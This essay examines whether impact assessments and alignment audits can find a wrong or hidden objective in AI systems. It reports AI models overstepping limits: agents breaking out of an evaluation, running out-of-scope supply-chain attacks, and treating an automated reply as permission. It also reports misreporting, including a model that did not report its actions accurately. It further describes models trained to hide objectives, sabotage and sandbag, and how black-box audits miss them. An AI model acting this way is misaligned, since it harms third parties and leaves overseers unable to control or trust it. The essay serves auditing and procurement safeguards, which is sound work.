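Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessments, along with attention from Congress, the public and the advisory committee, greatly helped this scrutiny of the programme's objective. They may be right, since a published description of a system gives outsiders something to examine. But they don't show that anyone identified the mismatch in a privacy assessment. An outside auditor was the one who stated it clearly, after field tests, although a careful reader of the proposal could have asked in 2005 what would happen if a visitor gave the form to someone else.

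### How far this record applies to software

Software should be easier to assess than a dam. British auditors could not test 44 per cent of the environmental predictions, even years later. The benefit office could check a forecast against old cases before launch and compare several targets using the same files, whereas a planner cannot build several dams to compare them. Gaps in the recorded outcomes limit this advantage, and changes in behaviour after launch are as hard to forecast for software as for a road.

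A second reason for optimism is that agencies have more incentive to correct a wrong target than to protect privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that agencies resist privacy assessments because privacy is a secondary duty that often conflicts with their main work. A wrong target interferes with the main work, so a fraud department should want to know if its model finds less fraud than it could. Homeland Security gave up its radio tags because they did not work for their intended purpose, not because they threatened privacy. But this incentive is much weaker if the agency also measures its success with the wrong target. A fraud department that reports "errors found" to ministers would look worse after correcting its model.

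The main difficulty is that older assessments have usually taken a project's purpose as given. Haigh and colleagues found that health assessments often could not influence whether a proposal went ahead, only how officials carried it out. Hertin and colleagues, cited in the Scottish Government review, found few cases in which an assessment fundamentally challenged how officials had defined the problem. An environmental assessor can still help within those limits, for example by making a new road quieter for the people who live beside it, but if a model predicts the wrong thing, advice on reducing its side effects does not correct the main fault.

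But the same review quotes a proposal by Harris-Roxas and colleagues that health assessors should consider different ways of understanding a problem, and what a policy is trying to achieve. Their example is malaria, which officials could treat as a problem of standing water, of barriers to using bed nets or of poor access to treatment. An assessor at the benefit office could likewise ask whether a confusing application form had caused the 1,200 honest mistakes. The office might then rewrite the form and leave its investigators to look for fraud.

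Stronger enforcement could make agencies take such questions more seriously. The American environmental law of 1969 didn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the impact statements it required, and many agencies resisted it at first. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, this changed after a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidelines and courts began to halt projects with inadequate statements. When they wrote, nobody had yet challenged a federal privacy assessment in court. But judges and auditors can enforce only what the rules require, and none of the five government instruments for assessing algorithms clearly requires an agency to compare its target with its goal.

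## Whether audits can find a wrong objective in a language model

An official can compare a system's target with the programme's goal only if somebody can name the target. When an agency trains its own model, the developers can point to a column of data as the target, but no such column exists for the agency's task when it buys a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots.

The developer of a language model first trains it to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Most developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This training may give the language model objectives that nobody wrote down, and even the developer may not know what they are.

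Suppose the invented benefit office buys such a model and tells it to pick out applications that are probably fraudulent. The instruction matches the office's goal, but nobody trained the model on the office's proven frauds. The model may instead pick out applications with missing documents or clumsy English. The office sees only the model's choices and the reasons it gives, which may be wrong. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models trained to reason in writing do not always state their reasoning accurately.

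This makes some of the usual questions less useful. If asked on a form what outcome the system predicts, the office could truthfully answer "highly rated text". US agencies must explain why the data behind high-impact AI are fit for the purpose, which is hard to do for training data they have never seen. The office can still usefully ask which cases would score highly without mattering to the programme, but it has to find the answer by experiment.

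### An objective planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how well audits work with an auditing game, in which one group trains a fault into a model and people who don't know what the fault is try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

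A reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for the quality of an answer. If raters tended to prefer long answers, for example, the reward model would give high scores to padding. A model with the planted objective would then pad its answers and do other things it had learnt that reward models overvalue. To identify the objective, an auditor who notices the padding must also work out what connects it with the model's other odd behaviours.

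*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. But the game shows that people can find an objective that a model was trained to hide. Nobody has yet run a comparable test on officials using assessment forms.

Marks and colleagues also questioned a model outside its usual role as an assistant in two ways. They had it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and they gave it plain text to continue without any chat format. A model may reveal information in these situations that it withholds as an assistant.

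What auditors can find depends partly on their access. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that a copy of the model withstood black-box testing, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An agency that uses a vendor's model over the internet usually has only black-box access.

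### Detection rates of automated auditors

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that can play repeatedly. One agent could chat with the model from Marks and colleagues' game, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The most important tools were the training-data search and the methods for reading internal activity, and a buyer normally has neither. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

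A second agent had an easier task because the researchers told it which behaviour to look for. It wrote a test for that behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 13 per cent, since the models and measures of success differed, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the right question. People who carry out impact assessments seem to have the same difficulty, because their concerns closely follow the form's prompts.

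*AuditBench* is a larger test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and passing off rigged solutions to impossible programming problems as genuine. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. One of the tools was Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source program that automatically tests models in a wide range of invented scenarios.

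| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions and follows up | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User messages, with prompts from a helper model | The model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with openings from a helper model | The model must begin its reply with chosen words | 51.6% |
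| Petri | The agent reads records of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Researchers alter the model's internal activity to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent less successful. When it read Petri's summaries, the agent often pursued suspicions they raised, such as self-preservation, and asked the model fewer questions of its own. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent's success also depended on how researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a future commercial model will resemble.

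Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an agent that always included flattery among them would always be right about the flattering models. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

A smaller game did include sound models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. Bowman, who audits the company's models before release, had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts of automated tests for the five models. He classified all five correctly, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss.

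On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Individual transcripts showed clear sabotage by the other two, but the software lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. A buyer who received only the summary would have missed both. None of the three models tried to hide its sabotage, so the result is little evidence of whether an audit would catch a model that performs slightly badly in ways that look like ordinary errors.

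### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that researchers plant them through narrow extra training, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Auditors also know there may be a fault to find, and researchers usually plant one they can describe in a sentence.

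A fault that arises naturally might have no single objective behind it. A February 2026 paper on Anthropic's research blog examines whether failing AI systems will consistently pursue unintended goals or take nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If their actions serve no goal, auditors could find a lot of bad behaviour but no objective that explains it.

In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than accidental ones. The models in *AuditBench* were trained not to confess, but a benefit office's tool that favours tidy applications would probably do so openly in every batch. The choice of comparison models can also make a planted fault harder to see. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, even the two sound models behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial models, and the average scores of all three saboteurs would have stood out against a commercial model's.

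*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) provides some evidence about a fault that arose naturally. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers divided the incident into four steps and used an automated auditor to invent scenarios that might produce the same behaviour in another model, GLM 5.2. They reproduced all four steps, but one occurred much less often than the others and took most of the computing power. The researchers told the auditor what to look for based on the incident, so the experiment doesn't show that the auditor would have predicted the attack.

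An agency with a small testing budget can also miss rare behaviour. If a tool does something harmful in one case in 1,000, a test on 300 cases has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The agency would need to test about 3,000 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the tool then handled 10,000 applications, it would do the harmful thing about ten times.

### Finding a behaviour without its cause

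The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It ran the tests in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

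These figures show what the model did, but not what objective it was pursuing. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which the model sometimes treated as approval. A model that put finishing the task above staying within its limits might do that, but so might one that was trying to stay within them and misread the reply. Testers could learn more by replying with a plain refusal. If the attacks stopped, a misreading would be more likely, although a model that put the task first might also stop when refused.

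AISI investigated the same kind of question after AI agents in its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given. On 23 October 2026 AISI published a further study of why the model involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack. If the first explanation is right, the objective may have been acceptable, and the fault lay in what the agent would do to achieve it.

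AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result can be much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its own tests, that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

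OpenAI did act on an internal finding about the next version. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

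This is one of the clearest public cases of a check before launch changing a decision. OpenAI could judge the model's behaviour unacceptable without knowing its objective. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company had not yet found the root cause, and planned to keep the same underlying model and train later versions with rewards for correct behaviour. That could fix the fault, or it could remove the behaviour only in situations that resemble the training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, but the release alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

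### What an agency can do before it buys

The benefit office can test whether a model serves the office's goal without finding out what objective the model has learnt. It could collect 300 old applications that investigators have examined thoroughly: 100 frauds, 100 honest mistakes and 100 correct applications. Suppose the model flags 55 of the frauds, 60 of the mistakes and 5 of the correct applications. This would show that the model can separate incorrect applications from correct ones, but not fraud from honest mistakes.

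The office can then estimate the results in practice, where honest mistakes are four times as common as fraud. At the same rates, the model would flag about 1,310 of the usual 10,000 applications, and only 165 of those would be fraudulent. The caseworkers found 160 frauds by flagging 1,000 applications. To learn why the model flags the applications it does, staff could use the method journalists used on Rotterdam's model, changing only how neatly an application is written to see whether the model's decision changes.

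The experiments also support testing on the agency's own cases. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs misbehaved mainly on work related to Anthropic and on some other programming tasks, so an auditor without such work to test them on would have struggled to tell them from the sound models. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Their measure of how closely the tests resembled real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate of cheating the tests found did not change significantly, so more realistic tests won't necessarily expose more faults. But an agency has case files that a developer lacks.

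For faults that its own tests can't reach, the agency can make the developer's audit a condition of the contract. A certificate saying that the model passed would tell it very little. It should ask for:

- the share of planted faults that the same auditors found in a blind test, and how often they accused a sound model
- the worst individual transcripts as well as the summary
- which tests the developer wrote after training, since a model may do well on tests that resemble its training
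- the exact version that the auditors examined

Audit results can be published too late to inform a purchase. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published its results on 28 September. An agency that bought the model between those dates would have had to decide without AISI's results.

An agency can also limit what the model can do. Waseem Ahmed, head of engineering at the company Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that organisations should block agents' access to the open internet unless a task needs it, and watch agents as they work. AISI has had to tighten security on the systems where it evaluates advanced models, and on 1 October 2026 it described the recent changes and the work that remained. AISI is a government agency limiting the risk from models it runs, but it has far more expertise than a typical benefit office and deliberately tests dangerous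 abilities.

The benefit office could let its model read applications and recommend cases, but not contact claimants, change records or open an investigation. Staff would have to consider each further action before approving it, because an automatic "use your best judgement" message gave GPT-6 Astra something it could treat as permission.

These limits wouldn't help if the model put the wrong applications at the top of the list, so the office would still need to investigate a random sample of those the model had not flagged. The office would also need to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changed the model, because results for one version may not hold for the next.
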